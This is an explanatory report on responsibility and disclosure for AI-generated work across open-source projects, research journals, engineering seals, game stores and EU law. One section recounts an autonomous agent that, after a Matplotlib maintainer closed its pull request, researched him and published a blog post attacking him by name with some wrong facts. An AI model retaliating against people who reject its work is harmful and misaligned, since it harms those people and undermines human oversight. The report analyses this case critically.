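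Some maintainers set the boundary by length instead. The *AI contribution policy* of Graphite, a graphics editor, lets contributors complete single lines with AI without disclosing it. They must disclose chatbot snippets of up to 40 lines, and may not submit agent-written pull requests. Godot, a game engine, presumes that a change of under 15 lines is trivial. Line limits are easier to apply than words like "significant", which many policies use, but a two-line change to password-checking code can do more damage than 200 lines of documentation.

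All these scales measure how much the AI wrote but give the reviewer little idea of how carefully the contributor checked it. PicoClaw's top level at least includes validation in its definition, so a contributor who chooses it also claims to have checked the AI's work.

### What happens to people who break the rules

Hora and colleagues counted 188 mentions of measures against low-quality AI contributions. Of these, 91 are about closing the pull request, often with little or no review. Another 39 are about banning the contributor, and 26 are about excluding autonomous agents. A few projects cap the number of open pull requests, require approval before anyone submits a large change, or have stopped taking changes from outsiders. Vitest, a test tool, has maintainers label a suspicious submission "maybe automated" and close it after three days unless a real person replies.

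The maintainers of Ghostty, a program for typing commands to a computer, use an unusually public sanction. They put people who submit bad work that is clearly AI-generated on a denouncement list, which blocks their future contributions and which other projects may consult. The sanction can therefore still affect contributors who move to another project. But a maintainer who misjudges a clumsy beginner could also damage the beginner's standing in projects that never received the work.

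GitHub has built some of these limits into its website. Since 17 June 2026, maintainers have been able to cap how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once. Since 28 October, they have also been able to automatically exempt people with old enough accounts or enough accepted changes. Chiang argues that the limits reduce the volume of bad submissions but do little for security, because attackers have often worked through accounts that a project already trusted. Nobody seems to have established yet how many good contributors the limits drive away.

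Many maintainers who accept AI-written code reject contributions from unsupervised agents. The Requests project permanently bans any account, human or not, that submits mass automated pull requests. The contribution guide for llama.cpp instructs any fully autonomous agent to stop and to remove the project from its list of targets. This works only if the agent reads the file and complies, and its operator may never see the instruction.

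### The agent that attacked a Matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun used the GitHub account crabby-rathbun to submit a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a widely used charting library. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act continuously with little supervision. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that Matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code. He had also reserved this task for beginners, and had spent longer describing it than it would have taken him to do it.

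The agent replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused Shambaugh by name of prejudice and gatekeeping. The agent had researched him but got some facts wrong. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent. The agent later posted an apology but left the original post online.

Six days later, the agent's operator came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. According to the statement that Shambaugh reproduces, the operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. By this account, the operator mostly sent it messages of five to ten words. When it reported comments on its pull requests, the operator usually told it to respond without asking first. They denied ordering the post or reading it beforehand. When the agent reported the angry reactions, they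 told it to "act more professional".

Shambaugh could not verify this. He estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human had written or prompted it while pretending to be an agent.

Who should answer for the post depends little on how likely it is that the operator ordered it. If they did, they are responsible in the ordinary way. If they didn't, they still gave an agent the means to publish, told it to handle criticism by itself and left it running for days after the attack, so Matthias's responsibility gap hardly arises.

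In practice, nobody fully answered for it. The operator gave an explanation and what Shambaugh considered a half-hearted apology, but while they stayed anonymous, nobody could verify the explanation or impose a penalty. They had also switched between models from several providers, so that no single company saw everything the agent was doing. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* does not identify the operator or the model. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and GitHub to preserve its account as a public record, and the account then became inactive.

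While covering the story, the news site Ars Technica published quotations attributed to Shambaugh that he had never written. After he pointed this out on his blog, Ars Technica withdrew the article and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations. Shambaugh knew whom to complain to, but Matplotlib's maintainers knew only the name of an account.

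## Authorship and AI-use statements in research papers

A change to the Linux kernel carries a sign-off that shows who is responsible for it, and separate lines can credit other people who helped. A research paper has only one list of authors, the byline, and the people on it both get credit for the work and must take responsibility for it. An AI agent that analyses the data and writes the first draft has done work that a person might expect credit for, but it cannot take responsibility for anything. So nearly all journals keep AI off the byline and ask the authors to explain elsewhere in the paper what it did.

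### The four criteria for authorship

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) publishes recommendations that many medical journals follow. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must have done all of the following:

1. made a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to collecting, analysing or interpreting its data
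2. drafted the paper or reviewed its intellectual content critically
3. approved the final version
4. agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which means making sure that someone properly investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity

An agent can analyse data and draft a paper, so it could plausibly meet the criteria on contribution and drafting, but it fails those on approval and accountability. An author's approval matters because the author will suffer if the paper turns out to be wrong. An agent can write "I approve this version", but it has no job or reputation to lose. It also cannot promise to help with an investigation, because the provider may have withdrawn the model by the time a reader finds an error. The ICMJE's own explanation is that chatbots cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work.

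The ICMJE also warns researchers not to use the criteria to exclude colleagues who did the work. Anyone who made a substantial contribution should have the chance to help draft, review and approve the paper. A junior researcher who analysed the data therefore has a good claim to authorship, whereas an agent that ran the same analysis is mentioned in the methods section. Writing assistance alone, such as polishing the prose, doesn't make a person or an agent an author.

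Humans may also fail to meet the criteria. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a dataset and asks it to find something publishable. The agent chooses the question, runs the analysis and writes the paper, and the researcher reads it critically and approves it. It is doubtful whether she contributed substantially to the design, analysis or interpretation. If she didn't, the paper has no eligible author. In practice she would probably list herself, because the ICMJE lets authors, not editors, decide who qualifies.

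### The ICMJE's 2026 section on AI

The ICMJE began requiring disclosure of AI assistance in May 2023, according to Editage's *2026 AI Guidelines from JAMA* (2026). In January 2026, the ICMJE added a separate section on AI to its recommendations (ICMJE, 2026).

Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, journals should ask everyone who submits a paper whether they used AI to produce it. Authors who did should describe how in both the cover letter and the paper. They should report AI help with writing in the acknowledgments, and the use of AI to collect data, analyse it or make figures in the methods section. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* adds that authors should name the tool and its purpose.

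Human authors are responsible for everything in the paper, including whatever the AI produced. They should review and edit the AI's output, cite sources properly and be able to state that the paper contains no plagiarism, even in text and images from a model. People who sign off kernel patches face a similar problem with code a model has memorised, but authors have better tools because software for comparing a manuscript with published text is common.

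If authors fail to disclose AI use, the journal may have to take corrective action, and in some circumstances it may treat the omission as misconduct. This leaves editors a lot of discretion. An author who forgot to mention that a chatbot had tidied one paragraph is presumably unlikely to be penalized, but one who concealed that an agent had done the analysis might be.

### How the rules differ between venues

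Manusights, a company that sells manuscript checks, read the AI policies of 49 publishers, societies and journals in October 2026. Its *Journal AI Policies in 2026* reports that 45 rule out AI authors, none allows them and four don't address the question. Forty-four require disclosure of AI use, but they differ on which uses count and where to report them.

The JAMA Network, a group of American medical journals, updated its rules in August 2026, and RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026) summarises them. Manusights' *Science (AAAS) AI Policy* summarises the rules at *Science*. *Nature* follows Springer Nature's *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers*. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) advises journals, so its position statement takes effect only through them. The preprint server arXiv posts papers before peer review.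 ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* applies to the 2027 International Conference on Learning Representations, a large machine learning conference. In a desk rejection, organisers reject a paper without fully reviewing its merits.

| Venue | What triggers disclosure | Where it goes | What is exempt | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAMA Network | AI used in the research, literature search, drafting or translation | Methods for research, Acknowledgment for writing, legends for charts | Grammar and spelling checks | Rejection, or correction after publication |
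| *Science* | Drafting, translation, data analysis, and code changes that affect what a program does | Methods for research, acknowledgments for writing; also the cover letter | Language polishing, literature searches, help gathering references | Editors may decline the paper |
| *Nature* | Generative AI use, including copy-editing | A declaration at the end of the paper; also Methods for research | No clear exemption | Depends on the case |
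| COPE | AI used for writing, images, or collecting and analysing data | Methods or a similar section | No stated exemption | Left to each journal |
| arXiv | Significant use of generative AI | In the paper, following the field's standards for reporting methods | Use that is not significant | One-year suspension for unchecked AI output |
| ICLR 2027 | Any task on a list of required disclosures | A mandatory section of the paper and the submission form | Nothing outright, but disclosure of many tasks is only recommended | Possible desk rejection for falsehoods or plagiarism |

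JAMA's new rules also prohibit some uses of AI even when authors disclose them. Authors may not use AI to generate or format references, draft opinion pieces and letters, or answer reviewers. AI-made clinical images are allowed only as part of a disclosed research method. The editors had seen more citations to papers that don't exist and a surge of opinion pieces and letters, often from people with no expertise in the topic. NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026) quotes the principle that authors are responsible for all content, "whether AI generated or assisted or produced solely by humans". According to Manusights, a missing disclosure can lead to rejection or correction.

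*Science* has relaxed its rules. In January 2023 its editor-in-chief, Holden Thorp, announced that authors could not use any text generated by AI, but the journal now allows it if they declare it. *Science* also lets authors use AI to help gather references without disclosing it, while *JAMA* forbids this even with disclosure. Springer Nature used to exempt AI copy-editing from disclosure and now asks authors to declare it, though elsewhere its guidance only encourages them to disclose light language help. Authors who resubmit a rejected paper to another journal may therefore have to rewrite the AI statement even though the work has not changed.

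### One paper under two sets of rules

In an invented case, Dana Whitlock asks a coding agent to build a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within a month. The agent cleans the records, writes the analysis code and drafts the paper, including the references. Whitlock and a statistician test the code and rewrite the discussion. The paper would suit either a medical journal or a machine learning conference.

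If she chooses a JAMA journal, the draft goes in the Acknowledgment section and the model in Methods. Editage notes that authors must also specify exactly what code the AI generated. The disclosure has to include the tool's name, version and manufacturer, the dates of use, what it did and where, and a statement that the authors take full responsibility. An adequate version might read:

> We used Codewright 4.1 (Acme AI) from 2 to 20 September 2026 to clean the records, write the code that fitted the model, and draft all sections except the discussion. Two authors tested the code on records they had analysed by hand. We take full responsibility for the accuracy and integrity of this material.

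Whitlock must discard the agent's reference list and build a new one with an ordinary reference manager. She must also answer the reviewers' criticisms without the agent's help, which will be hard if she doesn't understand the analysis.

ICLR requires Whitlock to fill in a section on AI use, which doesn't count towards the page limit. Disclosure is required when AI implements methods, cleans datasets or interprets results, but only recommended when it is used to "create or edit software code" or draft parts of a paper. Whitlock's agent implemented the method by writing the whole analysis, so she must disclose that work and any interpretation of the results the agent supplied. A less scrupulous author could describe the same work as help with code and leave it out.

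Unlike JAMA's disclosure, ICLR's sample statement has no place for the tool's name, so it has the same weakness as the kernel's bare "Assisted-by: LLM" line. But it does include a list of the required tasks for which authors did *not* use AI, so a reader can distinguish a paper whose authors interpreted the results themselves from one whose authors didn't mention whether they used AI to do so. Both JAMA's disclosure and ICLR's sample have room for how the authors checked the work.

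### Testing the accountability argument

The argument against AI authorship is that an author must be accountable for the paper, and an AI system cannot be, no matter how much of the work it did.

The argument is weakest on the duty to explain and correct the work. An agent can explain its code, rerun an analysis and repair an error, often sooner than a busy researcher would reply. But the people who question it cannot penalize it. A university can discipline a researcher who invents data, whereas a journal that barred a model would mostly inconvenience the model's other users. COPE adds that an AI system cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright agreements because it is not a legal entity. A change in the law could remove those legal obstacles, but it would not by itself give the system anything to lose.

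A more serious objection is that human co-authors often can't vouch for the whole paper either. The clinician who recruited the patients may not understand the statistics, and the statistician could not have examined the patients. The Council of Science Editors' *Authorship and Authorship Responsibilities* acknowledges that the ICMJE's criteria are not always practical as research draws on more disciplines and specialist writers.

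The ICMJE doesn't require every author to understand every part of a paper, but authors should know which co-author is responsible for which part and have confidence in the integrity of their co-authors' contributions. If someone questions the statistics, the clinician can refer them to the statistician. This works as long as someone understands each part. When an agent did the statistics, the questions have to go to whoever supervised it. If that person never understood the analysis, the paper has a named author but nobody who can explain the statistics, and keeping the agent off the byline doesn't fix that.

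On arXiv, each author takes full responsibility for all of a paper's contents, however they were produced. But CERN Courier (2026) reports that if a collaboration of thousands submitted an offending paper, arXiv would not suspend them all. It would rely on the collaboration to identify and punish the member who posted the paper, and might also suspend that member. For the same offence, arXiv could suspend all four authors on an ordinary paper for a year. The difference has a practical basis, but it shows that even those who enforce the rule don't always hold every author responsible for the whole paper.

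The accountability argument is therefore a good reason to require a human author, but a weaker reason to keep AI off the byline altogether, because a paper could list the AI as a contributor alongside a human who answers for it. Some researchers think that would be more honest. According to Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025*, almost all journals and conferences prohibit AI authors, which gives researchers an incentive to hide or minimise what AI did. The conference's organisers decided to try accepting AI authors.

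### A conference that required AI authors

At Agents4Science, held online on 22 October 2025, every paper had to have an AI as its first author, and humans could be co-authors. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. The organisers received 315 submissions, of which 253 were complete. Three language models reviewed each complete submission, human experts read the 79 with the highest scores, and the organisers accepted 48.

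Each team also had to estimate AI's share of four stages: developing the hypothesis, designing and running the experiment, analysing the results, and writing. They chose from four levels, ranging from at least 95% human to at least 95% AI. In 23.3% of submissions, AI had done at least 95% of every stage. Among accepted papers the share was 14.9%, which suggests that human involvement improved the work. But that is only about seven papers, and both figures rely on the teams' own estimates. AI tended to do more of the analysis and writing than of the hypothesis and design.

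Readers can learn far more about who did what from these checklist answers than from the byline. Every accepted paper listed a model as first author, yet in nearly half of them humans had done most of the work in at least one stage. A journal can require such a checklist without making the AI an author, and Bianchi and colleagues recommend that journals do so. This would address much of the worry that the ban on AI authorship hides AI's work, provided that authors fill in the checklist honestly. They may not do so if they expect disclosure to count against them.

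The authors were open about their AI use but evidently still left many references unchecked. The organisers' software searched the web for every reference and found no problem in 111 submissions, about 44%. In each of the other 142, it flagged at least one reference as possibly invented, though some of those may have been real but obscure.

The AI reviewers could not replace a person who could vouch for the work. On a scale from 1 to 6, OpenAI's GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.30 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 4.23. Gemini described one paper as "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had either left experiments unfinished or reported only the favourable ones. These models are now more than a year old, so their successors may well review better.

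### Penalties for invented references

An invented reference is unusually clear evidence of carelessness, because anyone can check whether it exists. Researchers at Columbia University checked 126 million references in 2.5 million biomedical papers. Their study, published in *The Lancet* and reported by The Next Web, found that about one in 2,828 papers from 2023 contained at least one fake reference, compared with one in 458 from 2025 and one in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026. They attributed the rise to AI writing tools. Lawyers have also cited invented references in court filings.

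The Association for Computational Linguistics rejected more than 100 papers that its 2026 conference had already accepted, after final checks found that they cited non-existent literature. This was one of the largest penalties on record for such citations. Software flagged the suspicious citations, and senior members of the programme committee confirmed by hand that the works did not exist. The organisers applied the rule whether a person or a model had written the reference, so they never had to prove that anyone had used AI.

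Other organisers have had to decide what to do after publication. An independent analysis found invented references in at least 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, another large machine learning conference. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (Jessica, 2026) describes the debate that followed over whether to retract such papers or let the authors correct them. The journal *Polar Research* has the strictest policy. Under its *LLMs (such as ChatGPT) and other artificial intelligence tools*, a paper with an AI-invented reference faces rejection without reconsideration during review, or retraction if someone finds the reference after publication. Authors can avoid rejection by showing that AI did not invent the reference.

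Retraction seems excessive if one false reference is in the background section and the results are sound. The argument for it is that authors imply they know what is in the papers they cite, so citing one that doesn't exist shows that their word is unreliable. Rejecting a submission is easier to defend because the authors can correct it and submit it elsewhere.

arXiv punishes the author instead of the paper. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced the one-year ban, as Research Information reported. According to CERN Courier, arXiv requires "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked AI output, such as invented references or a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. After the year, authors can apply for reinstatement, but some must first get their papers through peer review at a reputable journal or conference, typically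 three times. Research-integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) praised the policy but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale. arXiv has since limited each author to two new submissions a month, which at least requires no judgement about how anyone wrote them.

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) extended the penalties to reviewers for its 2026 meeting, warning that those who posted very poor reviews with false claims or invented references could have their own papers rejected. ICLR (2026) desk-rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions for procedural or content violations, which included many offences besides fake references.

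It is much harder to punish AI writing itself. NeurIPS used detection software from Pangram to enforce limits on AI-written text in its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. The organisers decided to desk-reject 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, and asked for evidence that humans had engaged substantially with another 123. They had tested the software for false positives, but an author who is wrongly flagged still has to prove that AI didn't write the text, whereas an author accused of inventing a reference need only produce the cited paper.

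So the most reliable penalties apply to an error that is easy to verify, and careless authors can avoid them by running a reference checker before they submit. Mistakes in the analysis are harder to find and may do more harm. If Whitlock's agent had dropped every patient who died within the month without telling her, her model would be misleading, but her references could all be genuine and her AI statement complete.

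## Professional seals and AI labels on designs

A researcher who signs a paper that an AI agent wrote without her may lose her reputation, but an engineer who signs a structural drawing made that way can lose her licence to practise. In the United States, each state licenses engineers and architects, and officials generally won't approve plans for a large building without a licensed professional's seal, a stamp with the holder's name and licence number. The holder may seal only work over which they had "responsible charge", meaning they personally directed and controlled it. A Linux contributor can sign code that they first saw when it was finished, as long as they review it, but an engineer who seals a drawing on that basis breaks licensing law, even if the drawing is correct.

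### What the seal certifies

The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), whose members are the state licensing boards, publishes a model law that defines responsible charge as direct control and personal supervision of engineering work. *Responsible Charge*, from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), adds that the engineer must be actively engaged "from conception to completion" and must make the engineering decisions personally or supervise the people who make them. Reviewing drawings afterwards doesn't count as responsible charge if the engineer took no part in the design.

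States word the duty differently. The Alabama Administrative Code requires the engineer to have made the decisions on technical matters of policy and design, so that clients can reasonably presume the person they hired did the work. Minnesota describes the signer as the person whose skill and judgment the document embodies and who assumes responsibility for its accuracy. New Mexico's statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, puts more weight on critical examination of the finished product, though it also requires direction and control.

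Architects work under much the same rule, sometimes called responsible control. According to CSI (2024), a construction industry association, the law typically requires a seal on only certain documents, but a licensed professional must be in responsible charge of all professional practice at every stage of a project. The partner who sealed the junior architect's staircase therefore had to direct its design as well as check the drawing.

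Plan-stamping means sealing work that one did not direct. NSPE calls it unethical, and state rules prohibit it. Building officials and occupants rely on the seal because they can't redo the design. Someone who sees only the finished drawing can check what the designer chose, but may not notice what the designer assumed or never considered. The prohibition also lets a licensing board act against plan-stamping before a structure collapses.

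The temptation to seal drawings without supervising the work is older than AI. Florida's engineering board, FBPE, warns about stamping drawings without meaningful oversight at a time when firms send drafting work overseas. The State of Oklahoma reports that its licensing board held a hearing in January 2026 about a firm's plans, which carried the seal of an engineer who had left in 2023 and had neither prepared nor approved them. The board concluded that the seal was fraudulent and that the firm had misled clients and permitting authorities about who was in charge.

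### A structural drawing made by AI

In an invented case, a client wants to turn part of an office building into an archive. Ruth Adeyemi, a licensed structural engineer, gives the floor plan to an AI design tool, which returns a complete drawing with beam sizes, connections and notes. She checks the beams against the load printed in the notes, and all of them are strong enough. But the tool used the load for an ordinary office. US building standards generally require a floor under library stacks to carry about three times that load, and the bending in a beam rises in proportion to the load, so the floor would be dangerously weak.

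Adeyemi would probably have caught this if she had directed the design. She would have settled the loads and the beam layout first and given them to the tool as constraints. She would then have compared the options it produced, rejected some, and recalculated the most heavily loaded beams by another method. NSPE's ethics board compares this to supervising an intern, whose recommendations an engineer should challenge and understand before accepting.

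The strictest version of these duties comes from the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025), whose *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* requires an engineer to "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". Adeyemi would have to be able to redraw the floor by hand, though she wouldn't have to do it. She must also supervise the work in progress as well as the final product. A tool that finishes a drawing in two minutes leaves almost no work in progress to supervise, so she would have to break the job into stages and lose some of the time the tool saves. She must also keep records of her inputs, the tool's output and how she validated it, which are her evidence that she was in charge if the board questions her seal.

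Rules written for human assistants can be hard to apply to AI. The Washington Administrative Code says direct supervision requires a contract or employment relationship between the licensee and the "unlicensed preparer", and a model can have neither. If the model counts as the preparer, nobody in Washington could lawfully seal its drawing. This problem does not arise if the model is only an instrument, like a calculator, because Adeyemi is then the preparer. North Carolina's rule avoids part of the problem because the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2024) removed the word "employee" from it.

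The seal makes Adeyemi answerable to the licensing board, but it doesn't settle whether the tool's provider owes compensation for a defective design file. In another statement, NSPE says that anyone who designs, deploys or oversees AI with a direct impact on public safety should meet the standards of engineering licensure.

### NSPE's Engineer A

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review publishes opinions on hypothetical cases. In one, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an experienced environmental engineer, Engineer A, can no longer rely on a retired mentor for help with writing and checking. Engineer A uses AI to draft a report on a groundwater contaminant and to produce plans for changes to groundwater infrastructure. Engineer A checks the report thoroughly against journal articles but gives the plans only a cursory review. The client finds that the plans have misaligned dimensions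 and omit safety features that local regulations require.

The board found the use of AI for the plans "not unethical per se", but Engineer A committed a violation by sealing them without having maintained responsible charge. The board was less critical of the report because it had stayed under Engineer A's direction and control. However, Engineer A had not documented the necessary technical citations and had put the client's private information into the AI software without permission.

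This seems hard to reconcile with NSPE's own definition of responsible charge, since the AI also wrote the first draft of the report and Engineer A reviewed it afterwards. The difference may be that Engineer A had already observed the site for over a year, gathered the material and refined the prompts, so the review was not their first involvement. Engineers who use fast design tools need to know how much prior involvement is enough, but that remains unclear.

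The board's treatment of confidentiality is too broad because it equated uploading information to "open-source" AI software with putting it in the public domain. That may be a fair warning about a public website, but an engineer can also run an open-source model on their own computer without sending the data anywhere.

### Competence, checking and telling the client

Licensing boards have mostly applied their existing rules to AI. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) treats AI as a tool like other software and concludes that no new rules are needed for now. NCEES adopted a position statement on AI in 2025, and Idaho's board sent it to licensees in January 2026. The cover letter in the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible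 Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) says that Idaho has not adopted the statement into law.

| Body | Competence | Checking | Telling the client about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSPE | Accept only work for which education or experience qualifies you | At least as much scrutiny as human work, with direction throughout | No duty unless the contract requires it, but consider it when AI plays a significant role |
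| Texas board | Don't use AI on projects outside your established competence | Review output for completeness, accuracy and accepted engineering principles | No stated duty; keep the client's data confidential |
| North Carolina board | Same as Texas | Direct the work throughout, be able to reproduce the output, keep records | No stated duty |
| NCEES | Don't use AI to practise outside your competence | Make independent checks before using the output; document methods, data and assumptions | No stated duty |

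The rule on competence matters because AI tools make unfamiliar work look easy. NSPE's board considered the same problem earlier, when an advertisement promised that a CD-ROM would let engineers design a highway by pointing and clicking, even if they had never designed one. The board held that it would be unethical to offer such services by relying on the CD-ROM.

The Engineer A opinion contradicts itself on whether engineers must tell clients they used AI. The board first reasons that AI "fundamentally shaped" the documents and that this warranted disclosure, under the duty to credit those to whom credit is due. It then concludes that there is no duty to disclose unless the contract contains one. The conclusion is easier to defend, because software isn't owed credit. But clients have other reasons to want to know, such as deciding how closely to read the plans. In practice, the duty of confidentiality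 may lead to disclosure anyway, since an engineer who asks permission to upload a client's data to an AI service has told the client about the AI.

According to Building Enclosure's *NCARB’s Issues Statement on the Use of AI in Architecture*, 150 members of architects' licensing boards attended a workshop on AI at the June 2024 meeting of their national council, NCARB. The council's directors later adopted a position on AI, citing questions about whether the technology might change the architect's responsibility and accountability.

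### Steam's label for buyers

Steam, Valve's online store for computer games, has required developers since 2024 to disclose AI-generated content, and it shows their disclosures to buyers on the store page. These disclosures don't name anyone who checked the AI's work, whereas the seal on a building's design, which the building's users may never see, names a responsible person but may reveal nothing about AI.

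Valve narrowed the rule in January 2026. PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form* reports that developers must disclose pre-made AI content if it appears in marketing or "ships with your game, and is consumed by players". That includes art, sound, writing and translation. Developers don't have to disclose AI tools that only make their work more efficient, and Video Games Chronicle's *Valve has ‘significantly’ rewritten Steam’s rules* confirms that this exemption covers code helpers. A studio could therefore have an agent write its whole program without needing a label, but would need one if it put a single AI-made banner on its store page. Valve's guide for developers, *Content Survey*, still lists code among the content to disclose, so developers have conflicting guidance.

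Developers of games that generate content while someone is playing must also tell Valve what safeguards prevent illegal output, and players can report such output through a button in Steam's overlay. Valve does not accept games that generate adult-only sexual content live. It reviews other games before release and compares the developer's survey answers with the game, but it would struggle to spot an AI-made texture that the developer had not declared.

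AI labels have become common on Steam. GamesRadar+'s *Valve doesn't want to talk about it*, using counts from the tracking site SteamDB, reports that 12,311 of the 29,554 games released in 2026 by 1 December (about 42%) carried a disclosure, up from 22% for 2025 and 12% for 2024. CriticalPixel's *Steam AI Disclosures Hit 49.9% of New Releases* (2026) cites a community analysis that put the share for October 2026 at almost exactly half. GaugeDB's *Steam games with AI disclosures* counts 18,890 labelled games across all years, 13.3% of those it checked. All these figures rely on what developers declared, so the rise may reflect more use of AI, more willingness to disclose it, or both.

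In We Love It's *AI Disclosures*, 65.6% of labelled games used AI for two-dimensional images and 13.9% for code, while 6.3% named no specific use. The labelled games range from hits such as *Arc Raiders* to releases that hardly anyone plays. Tim Sweeney, who runs the rival Epic Games, thinks stores should drop such labels because nearly all future games will involve AI. His objection is fair for a yes-or-no label but weaker for one that describes what the AI made, since a buyer who minds synthetic voices may not mind AI translation.

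### Europe's editorial exception

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act combines labels with accepted responsibility. It gives duties to providers and to "deployers", the organisations and professionals that use AI systems. As of December 2026:

- Providers must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, such as a chatbot.
- Providers must mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect.
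- Deployers must visibly label deepfakes, which are realistic but false images, audio or video, and AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest.

These duties began on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply with the marking requirement, and iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) reported that the requirement took effect that day. A structural drawing is normally neither a deepfake nor a text that informs the public, so its maker does not have to label it.

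Publishers need not label AI-generated text on matters of public interest if it has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. For example, a newspaper can publish an AI-drafted article about a town's flood defences without a label if an editor has checked it and the newspaper takes responsibility for it. A website that publishes the same article automatically must label it. The exception doesn't cover deepfakes, so a faked video of the town flooding would need a label even if an editor had checked it.

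The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, explains how to comply with the Act. One part covers machine-readable marking and another covers visible labels, including their design and placement and how to handle text under editorial responsibility. The code offers an optional EU icon in three variants. Signing the code is voluntary and adds no obligations beyond the Act, but the Commission plans to focus enforcement for signatories on whether they follow it. In *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), Jones Day expects the code to become an important reference point for showing compliance.

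There is a good case for the editorial exception, which gives publishers a reason to pay for an editor and gives readers somebody to complain to. If publishers only had to add a label, they could use it as an excuse to leave errors for readers to find. Readers would also soon stop noticing labels if every article made with any help from a model carried one.

But readers can't tell whether an unlabelled article was written by a journalist, drafted by a model and approved by an editor, or put out by a publisher that ignored the law. Review can also be superficial. Ars Technica took responsibility for its article about Shambaugh and withdrew it, but only after readers had seen the invented quotations. An editor may first see a text when it is finished. Reviewing only finished work isn't enough for an engineer's seal, and it's doubtful how much anyone can catch at that stage. North Carolina's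 engineers must at least keep records supporting their claim to have been in charge. Unless a publisher can produce similar records, a regulator has little evidence beyond the publisher's own claim.

Most readers of a report on flood defences probably care more about whether the figures are right than about who drafted the sentences, so the exception serves them reasonably well. It serves readers of a column arguing for the flood barrier less well, because part of the column's value is that a person came to that view, and an editor can't add that by checking the facts.

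## Whether people disclose AI use, and what disclosure costs them

Contribution policies, journal rules and Steam's labels all depend on people disclosing that they used AI. Researchers can count the disclosures, but they can only estimate how many people should have disclosed. For research papers, the share found to disclose AI use ranges from about one in a thousand to nearly two in three. Part of that range comes from where the researchers looked, and part probably reflects real differences between fields.

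### Disclosure in research papers

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) reports the lowest count. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found only 76 that disclosed using AI to help with the writing. The rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in the first three months of 2025. Even then, they estimate, papers with statistical traces of AI outnumbered papers with a disclosure by about 40 to one.

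The count is probably too low, because it covers statements in the methods and acknowledgments sections, and many of the journals He and Bu surveyed ask for a statement just before the references. But the search would have had to miss a great many statements to account for a gap of 40 to one.

Other researchers counted what authors declared when a journal asked all of them about AI use. *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026) covers the BMJ Group, which has required disclosure since April 2024, and *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* (Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues) covers the JAMA Network. Two smaller counts, *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* and *Lexical Diffusion*, cover published articles. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure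 in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) used a language model to find disclosure statements in papers from ICLR and from EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

| Count | What it covers | Number of papers | Share disclosing AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and Bu | Papers published since 2023, writing help only | 75,172 | 0.1% |
| *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* | Empirical articles in medical education | 2,046 | 2.5% |
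| Perlis and colleagues | Submissions to 13 JAMA Network journals, September 2023 to May 2025 | 82,829 | 2.7% |
| *Lexical Diffusion* | Articles in *Ophthalmology Science*, writing help only | 633 | 4.4% |
| AlFayyad and colleagues | Submissions to 49 BMJ Group journals, April to November 2024 | 25,114 | 5.7% |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi | Papers accepted at EMNLP 2025 | 3,216 | 40% |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi | Submissions to ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 64% |

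AlFayyad and colleagues suspect that authors underreport AI use, because earlier studies put it at between 28% and 76%. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, since a survey may count anyone who used AI for any research task, while the BMJ figure concerns one manuscript at a time. But evidence from manuscripts also suggests underreporting. The American Association for Cancer Research, which also requires disclosure, ran a detector over its submissions and found that fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their use of AI (Price, 2025, *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*).

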